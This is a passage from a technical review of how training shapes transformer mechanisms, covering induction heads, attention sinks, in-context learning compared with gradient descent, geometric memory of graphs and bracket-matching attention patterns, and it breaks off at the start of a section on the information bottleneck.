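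An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can read from. The inner product of the query with a key is that token's attention logit. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on into weights

aⱼ = e^(ℓⱼ) / Σ e^(ℓₖ)

which are positive and add up to 1, and the head mixes the value vectors in these proportions. At the start of training the logits are nearly equal, so the mixture is close to a plain average.

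### The induction head

Suppose a transformer reads the tokens

red 4 blue 7 red

and has to predict the next one. The answer is 4 if the earlier pairing still holds. An induction head produces it in two steps. In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity, so the vector at 4 now also records that "red" came before. In the second layer, a head at the final "red" attends to the position with this record and copies the token there, 4, to the output. The circuit needs two layers because the vectors at 4 and at the final "red" have nothing in common until the first head has acted.

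Nelson Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in 2021 by reverse-engineering small attention-only transformers. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues showed that it forms abruptly, early in the training of language models, just as the models get better at in-context learning (using information in the prompt without changing the weights).

### Learning from the output backwards

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied the order in which training builds the circuit. In their task, most characters are drawn according to how often each character follows the previous one in Shakespeare. A few trigger characters are instead always followed by the same character within a sequence, chosen at random for each sequence. When a trigger reappeared, a two-layer transformer predicted the next character with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer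 transformer.

To simplify the analysis, they froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. Three trained matrices then make up the circuit:

- K₁, in the first layer, matches each position to the one before it;
- K₂, in the second layer, matches a token to the copy of it that the first head made;
- O, also in the second layer, turns the retrieved token into a prediction.

Each matrix works as a memory for pairs of vectors. If a matrix W connects fixed input vectors e_z to fixed output vectors u_k, a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss adds

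η Σ (p(k|z) − p̂(k|z)) u_k e_zᵀ

averaged over the inputs z, where p is the true probability of output k and p̂ is the network's estimate. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so multiplying u_k e_zᵀ by e_z gives roughly u_k, and multiplying it by any other input vector gives almost nothing. Gradient descent therefore stores each pair in proportion to how far the network underestimates it.

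O can learn first because it does not need attention to be focused on the right character. Initially the second head returns an average over the whole sequence. When a trigger appears for the second time, the character that followed it the first time is certain to be in that average, while other characters are no more common than usual. The gradient therefore trains O to map each character in the average to the same character in the output. Predictions remain poor because the average does not single out the right character. But once O has learned this mapping, more attention to the right character would lower the loss, so K₂ receives a useful gradient, and then K₁ does.

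Bietti and colleagues proved that one gradient step on each matrix, in the order O, K₂, K₁, is enough to produce the circuit in an idealised setting with unlimited data. Since the proof imposes this order, it does not show that ordinary training follows it. Their experiments are better evidence that it does. When they froze O for the first 300 steps, the key matrices learned nothing, whereas O learned its pairs with both key matrices frozen. K₂ also learned more easily with K₁ frozen than K₁ did with K₂ frozen. The paper presents these experiments before the theorem, which suggests that Bietti and colleagues also observed the order first and explained it later.

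### Recovering a hidden graph

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, replaced the rule "look at the previous token" with an arbitrary one. A hidden graph, the same for all sequences, gives each position at most one parent among the earlier positions. Each sequence has its own random table π, where π(b|a) is the probability of token b when the parent is a. To predict well, the network has to learn the graph during training and estimate π from each sequence it is given. If every token's parent is the token before it, the solution is an induction head.

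They calculated the gradient of the first layer's attention logits. For the logit from position i to an earlier position j, it depends on

g(i, j) = Σ (π(b|a) / μ(b)) · P(token j is a and token i is b) − 1

averaged over the tables π. The sum runs over all pairs of tokens a and b, and μ(b) is the long-run frequency of b. When j is the parent of i, this expression equals a standard measure of dependence, the χ² mutual information:

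I = Σ P(a, b)² / (P(a)P(b)) − 1

The quantity g is zero when two tokens are independent. Any other earlier token is related to token i only through i's parent, so it cannot carry more information about i than the parent does. Nichani and colleagues used this to prove that g is largest for the parent. The parent's logit therefore grows fastest, until nearly all the attention from i goes to the parent. If a position has no parent, g is zero and its attention stays spread out.

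For example, if a table has two tokens and each token repeats its parent 90% of the time, g is 0.64 for the parent, 0.51 for the grandparent and 0.41 for the great-grandparent.

This goes well beyond the known circuit because it specifies the first layer's attention pattern for any graph of this kind. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a range of graphs, and the relevant block of first-layer weights came to match the graph each time. However, they had used the trained weights to decide which blocks the theory could leave out. In Worrall's terms, the choice of blocks was an input to the theory, but the pattern inside the remaining block was not.

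The proof also assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, starting with the first, and that the second layer already has a faint version of the right pattern. Bietti and colleagues used the reverse order. Because both proofs train the layers separately, neither establishes what happens when all the layers learn together.

When tokens have several parents, Nichani and colleagues constructed a solution by hand in which each first-layer head attends to a different parent. Transformers with two or three heads learned this arrangement in training. No one has proved that they must, because the heads start out interchangeable and something has to assign them different parents.

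### Training every weight together

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) removed the imposed order. Their transformer reads N pairs of items and labels, all random vectors, and then has to give the label for one of the items. It has 28D² weights, all starting at zero, where D is the length of each vector. They proved that training moves the weights along at most 19 independent directions, whatever D is. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together leaves the data statistically the same, so the average gradient cannot change either. The only matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity matrix, so each block of weights reduces to one or two numbers.

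In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and these three form an induction head. α makes each label attend to its item, β makes the query attend to the label whose item matches it, and γ copies that label to the output. Gautam Reddy had already used a model with three such parameters in 2023, but assumed them instead of deriving them from the weights.

Muşat and colleagues then analysed gradient flow for these three numbers alone. At first the second head returns an average of about 2N vectors, so the right label makes up only a small part of it, and the gradient on γ is proportional to 1/N. The signal for β also passes through the untrained first head, which dilutes it by another factor of N. So γ emerges in a time proportional to N, and β in a time proportional to N². Once both have emerged, α has a strong gradient and emerges soon after. This order matches the one Bietti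 and colleagues had seen.

The total time is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. Muşat and colleagues found this scaling when they trained the toy network with different values of N. The scaling is a better candidate for an advance prediction than the order, which was already visible in their earlier training curves. The theorem assumes that the other 16 numbers stay at zero and that the query always refers to the last pair.

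*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) analyzes a more standard design, with relative position encodings, an MLP layer and layer normalization. It shows that gradient descent learns an induction head in a reduced version, where only the position encodings and attention are trainable and the other parts are close to optimal from the start.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the symmetry argument to a family of tasks and used it to study competition between circuits. A network can often predict a token by memorising its usual successor, without reading the context. In their experiments it learned this shortcut first, which left the induction head with less to learn from. They proved that the shortcut multiplies the gradient on the induction head by approximately

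f + (1 − f)v

where f is the fraction of queries that are rare tokens, too rare to memorise, and v is the fraction of common tokens whose successor in a given sequence is not the usual one. If both are 10%, the gradient falls to 19% of its former size. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient grows by a factor of b. Experimenters already knew that rare tokens, varied successors and repetition encourage in-context learning, so the formulas make a known effect precise.

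The same work shows that it can be hard to predict which circuit will form. A three-layer transformer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The starting weights determined which one formed, but not in the obvious way. For example, a larger starting weight on a component of the first of these circuits tended to favour the second. The proofs also cover only networks that start inside the small set of directions. Musat and colleagues saw ordinary networks move towards that set during training but did not prove that they must.

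*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies a similar symmetry argument to a second layer with two competing heads, one that moves forward through a graph and one that backtracks.

The tests of these gradient calculations used toy networks, and the history of induction heads in language models is more complicated. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls induction heads a success story for the study of training, but cites findings that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it. A theory of how induction heads form does not explain why models come to rely on them less.

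### Why the first token attracts attention

In many heads of pretrained language models, the first token receives most of the attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is unusually short in those heads, and its vector in the residual stream is unusually long. All of this was common knowledge by 2024, and part of it had a plausible explanation. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something, and attending to a token with a very short value vector barely changes the head's output.

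Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, derived how training could produce this arrangement. In their toy task, every sequence opens with a special start token, and most characters are chosen using the Shakespeare table. But after any of three trigger characters (t, e and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so an h followed by a t is followed by another h.

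In a one-layer transformer, the MLP layer learned the table and the attention head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At other characters, where there was nothing to copy, it attended to the start token. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. When they removed the head's output, copying failed but the other predictions were as good as before.

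Their analysis begins when the MLP has already learned the table. For a character v that is not a trigger, let α_v be its attention logit on the start token, and set its other logits to zero. Let β be the start token's value vector, and R the sum of the value vectors of the M ordinary characters in the sequence. The network's scores for the next character are then

log p_v + (e^(α_v) β + R) / (e^(α_v) + M)

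where p_v holds the correct probabilities. The first term alone would give a perfect prediction. The second can only do harm, unless it adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gradient flow reduces the harm in two ways, and each strengthens the other:

1. If β is short, or has equal entries, a higher α_v dilutes R, so the gradient raises α_v. Once α_v is large, the remaining noise is roughly proportional to e^(−α_v), and the loss it causes to e^(−2α_v). The logit therefore grows at a rate proportional to e^(−2α_v), which makes it increase as ½ log t. Every tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15.
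2. If α_v is large, β dominates the output, so the gradient removes whatever part of β would change the probabilities. A vector with equal entries remains, and it is shorter than the random starting vector by a factor of about the square root of the vocabulary size. For 64 characters, that is a factor of 8.

The harm disappears when β = c − e^(−α_v) R for some constant c, because the start token's contribution then cancels R, leaving only a constant. All the characters share one β, so it can cancel R for all of them only if α_v is the same for every v. At this end point, every character other than the triggers gives the start token the same attention logit.

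The derivation has some weak points. It takes the general pattern of attention from the trained toy network and assumes that R is the same in every sequence. It also allows training to end at any value of α, including small ones, so it does not prove that a sink must form. Guo and colleagues note that in practice the trained networks ended with large logits.

### From the toy task to OLMo

Guo and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. They focused on layer 24 and the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In this prompt, the full stop was a second sink. Average attention to the two sinks rose quickly to between 90% and 100% and stayed there, while the sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

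To test for equal logits, they added one of 128 random tokens to the end of the prompt and recorded its attention logits on all the earlier tokens. The logits on the two sinks varied much less than those on other tokens. According to Guo and colleagues, nobody had documented this before. They summarise the comparison as follows:

| Behaviour during training | Theory | Toy network | Language model |
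|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on the sink, relative to other tokens, grows with the logarithm of time | consistent | consistent | inconclusive |
| Sink's value vector keeps shrinking | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Sink's residual vector grows linearly | inconclusive | consistent | consistent |
| Other tokens give the sink nearly equal logits | consistent | consistent | consistent |

The prediction in the first row is the most precise, and the one that OLMo did not clearly confirm. The relative logit grew roughly logarithmically between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but not throughout training. Even in the toy network, it grew logarithmically only from step 1,000 to 10,000, then sped up, and levelled off around step 100,000. The linear growth in the third row appeared only in toy networks with at least three layers, while the theory describes networks with one layer.

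The equal logits are still the best example of a gradient analysis correctly predicting a new detail inside a pretrained language model. But the evidence comes mainly from one layer of one model and one short prompt, and the same group made and tested the prediction. It also doesn't show that the logits became nearly equal for the reason the theory gives.

The division into active and dormant states also carried over. In Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 attended to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also switch with context, often under less obvious conditions.

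The theory also suggests how to prevent sinks. With ReLU in place of softmax, attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, so a dormant head can give every token a weight of zero. As Guo and colleagues had predicted, this change removed the sink on the toy task and kept the sink token's value vector from shrinking. In three-layer toy networks, it also removed the very long residual vectors. Replacing Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) removed the long residual vectors but left the sinks. Researchers also suspect that Adam gives the residual stream its preferred axes.

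Guo and colleagues tried both changes only on the toy task. They cite a concurrent study in which Xiangming Gu and colleagues prevented attention sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which also lets all the attention weights be small.

### Later tests of the feedback loop

Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, tried to break the loop directly. In ordinary attention, the gradient on the value vector Vⱼ is

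∂L/∂Vⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ ∂L/∂zᵢ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j and zᵢ is the head's output at i. A token that receives a lot of attention therefore also receives a large gradient, which can shrink its value vector. Bu and colleagues multiplied each value vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the vector itself. When the gate closes, the token contributes nothing and the gradient on its value vector vanishes.

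Bu and colleagues report much weaker sinks and more stable value vectors. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit the older explanation, because any gate gives a head another way to output nothing. Bu and colleagues argue that their gate works better than earlier ones computed from the layer's input. But under their formulas, closing either kind of gate cuts off the gradient, so the evidence that their version is better has to come from the experiments.

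Other papers examine individual links in the loop. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that if the gradients arriving from later tokens share a common component, the average squared gradient on a token's value vector has a lower bound that grows with the square of the total attention the token receives. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed two models through training, one with a gate after attention and one without. In the ungated model, the first token's value gradients became unusually large in the same middle and late layers where the token became a sink. The gate weakened both the sink and the gradient increase. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes an experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave the token more than 75% of their attention, and concludes that the vector carries no useful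 information in those heads.

The layers in which sinks form are harder to reconcile with the theory. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three language models, each with about a billion weights, through training and found no sinks in the first two layers at any point. Guo and colleagues' toy transformer, however, forms a sink in its only layer. If the feedback loop is all that matters, a dormant head should be as useful in layer 1 as in layer 20. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* suggests that a dormant head is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several tokens, but does not develop this into a quantitative theory.

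Experiments on deeper networks also suggest that attention sinks depend on earlier layers. When Guo and colleagues disabled the first block of a deeper toy network, the sink in the next attention layer disappeared. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the geometry of the residual stream changes over the two or three layers before a sink appears. Editing that geometry altered sinks in later layers, even though attention in the edited layer stayed the same. In Qwen2.5, an edit that suppressed the sink also weakened the next layer's tendency to attend to the first token, but later layers could rotate or weaken the change.

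## Do networks use the mechanisms that theory shows they could use?

Trained networks often use a different mechanism from the one theory shows they could use. A theorist can prove that a mechanism is possible by choosing a network's weights by hand and showing that the network performs the task. The proof does not establish that training would produce those weights, and many other weights may work equally well.

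### Gradient descent inside a prompt

In 2022 and 2023, several groups suggested that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by running gradient descent within their activations. Their standard toy task is linear regression. The prompt contains n examples, each a list of d numbers xᵢ with an answer yᵢ = w*·xᵢ, and ends with a new list x whose answer the network has to predict. The hidden weights w* stay the same within a prompt but differ between prompts.

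Ordinary gradient descent on this problem starts from w = 0 and lowers the loss

R(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η therefore gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the predicted answer for x is

w·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention head without softmax can compute exactly this sum. Its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the yᵢ, so each example contributes yᵢ in proportion to how well xᵢ matches x. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that do this.

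Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked whether such weights are also the best ones. They proved that they are for a single attention layer without softmax, if the inputs and hidden weights follow Gaussian distributions. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared error of the one-step prediction, as a share of the variance in the answers, is

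1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n

The remaining error is smallest at η = n/(n + d + 1), the step size in the theorem. With 20 examples of five numbers each, η is 0.77 and the remaining error is 23%. One step is the best this layer can do, but it is a crude way to solve the regression, since the answers contain no noise and five examples would be enough to find w* exactly.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimal layer takes smaller steps in the directions with more variance. For a direction with variance λ, the step size is

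1 / ((n+1)λ/n + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/n)

With many examples, this is close to 1/λ. With few examples, the second term shrinks all the steps, which keeps a small sample from having too much influence. This adjustment of the gradient is called preconditioning.

A stack of L such layers can take L steps. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues mostly proved a weaker result, that the weights that implement these steps are a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Their experiments with three layers agreed with the structure they had derived. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues soon proved that training by gradient descent reaches the optimum with one layer.

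Experiments on toy networks had already supported the idea. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on regression prompts and found that the transformers' answers closely matched those of gradient descent or ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained transformers approximate gradient descent and can also learn to correct for the curvature of the loss. Ahn and colleagues later derived the corrected method from one of the critical points they analysed, so that part of the theory explains a finding that had already been made. The formula for the step size is more specific, but it applies to a network trained only on regression problems.

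### The same claim about language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) distinguishes the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The toy results offer little support for the second claim.

One of their objections is that von Oswald's query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, whereas the model's actual matrices have far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence, because rotating the activation space would produce matrices that perform the same computation with hardly any zeros.

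Shen and colleagues' test of example order is more informative. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. When they put eight labelled news stories in LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. The probabilities varied much less when they trained the model further on the examples, even with SGD or Adam, which can depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent on the average loss, but the model could still be taking something like a gradient step that gives more weight to some positions.

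Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of fine-tuning and in-context learning directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from each of four classification datasets, updating either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning was also less accurate in most settings. On the news stories, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. The researchers describe the 69% as comparable to what in-context learning achieved with far fewer examples.

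The low overlap is weaker counterevidence than it looks, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates or durations mostly had low overlap with one another too. The researchers also could not test every part of the model that might play the role of w.

Damai Dai and colleagues had reported evidence for a stronger claim, that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the whole language model. In their experiments, examples in the prompt shifted the attention outputs in a similar direction to fine-tuning. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in how this similarity was measured. The measure scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the original output, which left a shared component in both differences. Two unrelated random changes could therefore have a similarity of 0.25.

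With the corrected measure, untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples, scored about as high as the trained model. On one set of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05 and an untrained one scored 0.09. A second measure, based on attention logits, gave mixed results. The trained model scored much higher on one dataset, at 0.31 against 0.05, but about the same or slightly lower on others.

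Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt the stronger claim. Fine-tuning changes each layer using gradients from later layers, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the layers before it. They tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction of the next token. The average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. This is not evidence against the toy construction, where the problem does not arise because the implicit model is a single list of weights w.

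### Heads that identify the task

Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) compared two possible sources of in-context learning in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The first was induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The second was function-vector heads. A function vector is a head's average output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its function vector and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

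Next they disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy little more than disabling random heads did, as long as the strongest function-vector heads remained. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

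This conflicts with earlier work that credited induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the conflict to different metrics. The earlier work measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads for that measure in all but the smaller models. Many function-vector heads also behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

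*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar heads in the middle layers. These heads attend mainly to the last item of each example, and their outputs resemble function vectors. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies another type of head, which copies concepts that span several tokens.

These studies suggest that examples mainly help a language model select a task it has already learned. They did not test for gradient descent, however, and a model could compute a function vector in many ways. Shen and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for why a few examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. The evidence comes from tasks in ordinary language, so a language model might still do something closer to regression when the prompt is a list of numbers.

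A different theory makes a weaker claim about mechanisms. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that any good next-token predictor must learn from context if its training sequences come from a mixture of sources. Earlier tokens help identify the source, so predictions should improve along the sequence. The theory gives the rate at which the loss falls, and experiments on synthetic data matched it. The theory doesn't specify which components produce the improvement, so it could be true whether a model uses gradient steps, function vectors or belief states.

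### Facts as a table of pairs

A similar gap between possible and actual mechanisms appears in theories of how networks store facts. Theorists have extended the pair memories that Bietti and colleagues found in induction heads to facts in general, under the name associative memory. Each entity u has a random vector e_u, nearly orthogonal to the others, and a matrix W stores the pairs, so that the score

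e_vᵀ W e_u

is close to 1 for recorded pairs and close to 0 for all others. The vectors are arbitrary labels in this theory, and only W contains the facts.

Associative-memory theory explains storage capacity well. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Nichani and colleagues that an MLP layer with fixed m-dimensional embeddings and at least m² weights can store roughly m² pairs. Such a layer with 400-dimensional embeddings could hold about 160,000. The same work shows that, for a simple loss, a single gradient step is enough to create the table of pairs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept the theory as adequate for unrelated facts, such as the capitals of countries, but question it for facts that are linked to each other.

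### Finding the start of a path

The test uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length ℓ lead out from one root. A transformer memorises a single large graph from training examples that each give a node and one of its neighbours. It also learns to find paths. Given the last node on a path, it must list the nodes from the root to that node.

The first node after the root is difficult to find because the network has to trace the path back from its far end. Later nodes are easier, since each is a neighbour of the one before. In the hardest version of the task, the researchers trained the network to give only the first node for three quarters of the paths, then tested it on the rest.

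With a lookup table, the network would have to learn to chain about ℓ lookups. A chain with one wrong link gives an answer no better than a guess, so getting only some links right does not lower the loss. Since the number of possible chains grows exponentially with ℓ, the time needed to learn the right one should too. This argument is informal. Most proofs that such compositions are hard to learn concern the worst case in a class of functions, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether any of these proofs applies to this task. But the argument is consistent with an earlier experiment, where models failed even on tiny graphs when the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights.

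When the graph was stored in their weights, both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture without attention, learned to find the first node on unseen paths. Accuracy reached 100% in some cases, and the tests included graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps.

The embeddings explain how this was possible. The vector for the far end of a path was closer to the vector for that path's first node than to the vectors for the first nodes of other paths. The network can therefore compare the far end with each neighbour of the root and choose the closest match in one step, instead of doing a chain of lookups. Models failed at the path task when the researchers froze the embeddings. This supports the idea that the arrangement makes the task learnable, although it does not show exactly how the trained network uses it.

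The theory wrongly assumed that the embeddings were fixed labels. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the alternative geometric memory, because the embeddings' positions encode relationships between nodes that never appeared together in training.

### Why do the nodes form a map?

The same arrangement of nodes appeared when the researchers trained networks only on single edges, so the path-finding task is not needed to produce it. A lack of capacity to store the edges in a table does not explain it either, since the networks they tested on small graphs could memorise every edge with frozen embeddings.

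The table isn't harder for gradient descent to find, either. In wide networks on small graphs, it formed within two steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry also isn't much more compact, because storing a sparse graph as a table takes at most about twice as much information.

To find a partial explanation, the researchers studied a simpler model related to Node2Vec, a method for assigning vectors to the nodes of a graph. The model scores v as a neighbour of u by e_u·e_v, with no matrix between the two vectors, so it cannot store the edges in an ordinary lookup table. When trained on the same edges, this model produces similar but tidier geometries.

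The model's vectors line up with the leading eigenvectors of A − D, where A has a 1 for every edge and D lists the number of edges at each node. If every node has the same number of edges, these are also the leading eigenvectors of A. They reflect the graph's large-scale structure because the entries of Aˡ count the walks of l steps between nodes, and raising A to a power increases the relative weight of its largest eigenvalues. For example, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 has twice the weight of one with eigenvalue 1 in A, but 1,024 times the weight in A¹⁰. A model that keeps only the leading eigenvectors of A therefore also captures long-range connections approximately. The calculation resembles the one that places the months on a circle.

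Earlier theories explained why embeddings focus on the leading eigenvectors by assuming too few dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or training on walks of several steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed all three conditions and still saw the same focus. With 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, the model used only two for a cycle. They observed that the other eigenvectors fade from the embeddings while the gradient along the leading ones falls to zero, so training settles on the leading ones. They have only a partial proof of this.

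The simple model cannot explain why a deeper network, which has room for a table and quickly builds one, later develops a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave that question open. They conjecture that transformers have less tidy geometries because they end up with a mixture of the two kinds of memory.

Other experiments suggest that networks do not always develop this geometry. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to name a neighbour of each node in graphs of 60 nodes. Accuracy was above 99.9% for every type of graph. However, the correlation between distances in the graph and distances between final-layer activations was only 0.04 for chains and cycles, while it reached 0.63 for small-world graphs, which combine local connections with random shortcuts. The pattern was similar when the input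 was a walk of eight nodes.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry, because every node in a cycle plays the same role and the task does not favour any particular arrangement. Symmetry cannot be the whole explanation, because the Node2Vec model still arranges a cycle in two dimensions. Reddy and colleagues' measure may also miss some kinds of structure. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that some networks place neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This zigzag follows from the graph's negative eigenvalues and encodes the graph's structure, but it would weaken the correlation with distance.

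It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. The path-star networks learned arbitrary symbols, and language models have had mixed results in tests of whether they can combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step.

### Brackets without a stack

For nested brackets, theorists predicted that networks would not need the tidy mechanism people expected. A Dyck language consists of balanced strings of brackets of several types, so [()] is valid but ([)] is not. The bounded version limits how deeply brackets can be nested. To predict a closing bracket, a network must identify the type of the last unmatched opening bracket.

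To match brackets, a programmer would normally use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. An attention head could do the equivalent by attending to the last unmatched bracket. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues reported this attention pattern in trained transformers in 2020, and Shunyu Yao and colleagues later constructed a transformer that works this way.

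*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that many other attention patterns work equally well. It considers two-layer transformers whose first layer provides only the type and depth of each bracket. When the second layer attends equally to every token, an opening bracket of a given type and depth contributes a vector b and its partner contributes −b, so matched pairs cancel. After the sequence `([]`, for example, only the vector for a round bracket at depth 1 remains. The MLP can then predict a round closing bracket, the only valid one, although no head attends specifically to the unmatched bracket.

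Attention can also be uneven. Let the current token give an opening bracket the attention logit ℓ₁ and its partner ℓ₂. If the value vectors are b and −cb for some constant c, the pair contributes, up to a common scale,

e^(ℓ₁)b − c·e^(ℓ₂)b

This is zero whenever ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = log c, so the contributions cancel for every current token as long as that difference between the two logits stays the same. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. A head can meet it while giving any matched pair a lot of attention or very little, so the condition leaves the overall pattern largely undetermined.

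They also proved that, under a mild assumption about the value matrix, the condition is necessary for perfect prediction at every length. If a matched pair left a remainder, a sequence could contain so many copies of the pair that the remainders would outweigh the unmatched brackets. For sequences of length N, an approximate version requires the remainder to be at most proportional to 1/N.

Wen and colleagues tested whether gradient descent tends to find the stack-like pattern among all these solutions. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Every network predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the random starting weights, learning rate and position encoding. Networks with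 attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

The researchers trained each design from 40 random starts and compared the networks' attention on the same 16 brackets. The average squared difference between two networks was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for random attention patterns. When they fixed the first layer to provide only bracket type and depth, in one particular encoding, the difference fell to 0.24. Training was therefore fairly consistent in one version of the setting the theorem covers, even though the theorem allows many solutions there.

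The prediction that attention need not resemble a stack is also not very specific, since almost any other pattern would agree with it. The balance condition is a stronger test, because networks that violate it should fail on long sequences. Wen and colleagues tested this on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets and found that networks with larger violations were less accurate. They then penalised networks during training for changing their output when balanced brackets were placed before the sequence, which reduced violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. The theory therefore correctly identified a property that matters for generalisation, though the group that derived the condition also tested it, and only in toy networks.

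Readable patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained some transformers to copy a sequence of brackets, which the networks could do by passing each token through the residual stream without using attention. In one of these transformers, a head still attended mainly to closing brackets, a pattern that looks meaningful but has nothing to do with copying.

Wen and colleagues also proved that a single weight matrix can be equally uninformative. Setting some weights in one large random transformer to zero can produce two networks that behave differently, even though any chosen matrix is kept the same in both. The result concerns what weights can represent, not what training produces. Wen and colleagues direct their criticism at methods that examine one component in isolation, and do not think it undermines work that traces a complete circuit, such as the comparison of the clock and pizza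 algorithms.

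## Which details left out of a theory have overturned its predictions?

The activation function, the optimiser and the training target have each overturned a prediction about what training produces inside a network. Theorists had treated all three as minor details. Each prediction still has defenders, and a narrower version of each has held up.

### The activation function

In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a network learns by squeezing its input through an "information bottleneck". If X is the input, Y the correct answer and T the activations of a hidden layer, a good layer keeps

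I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

as small as possible. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the value of information about the answer.

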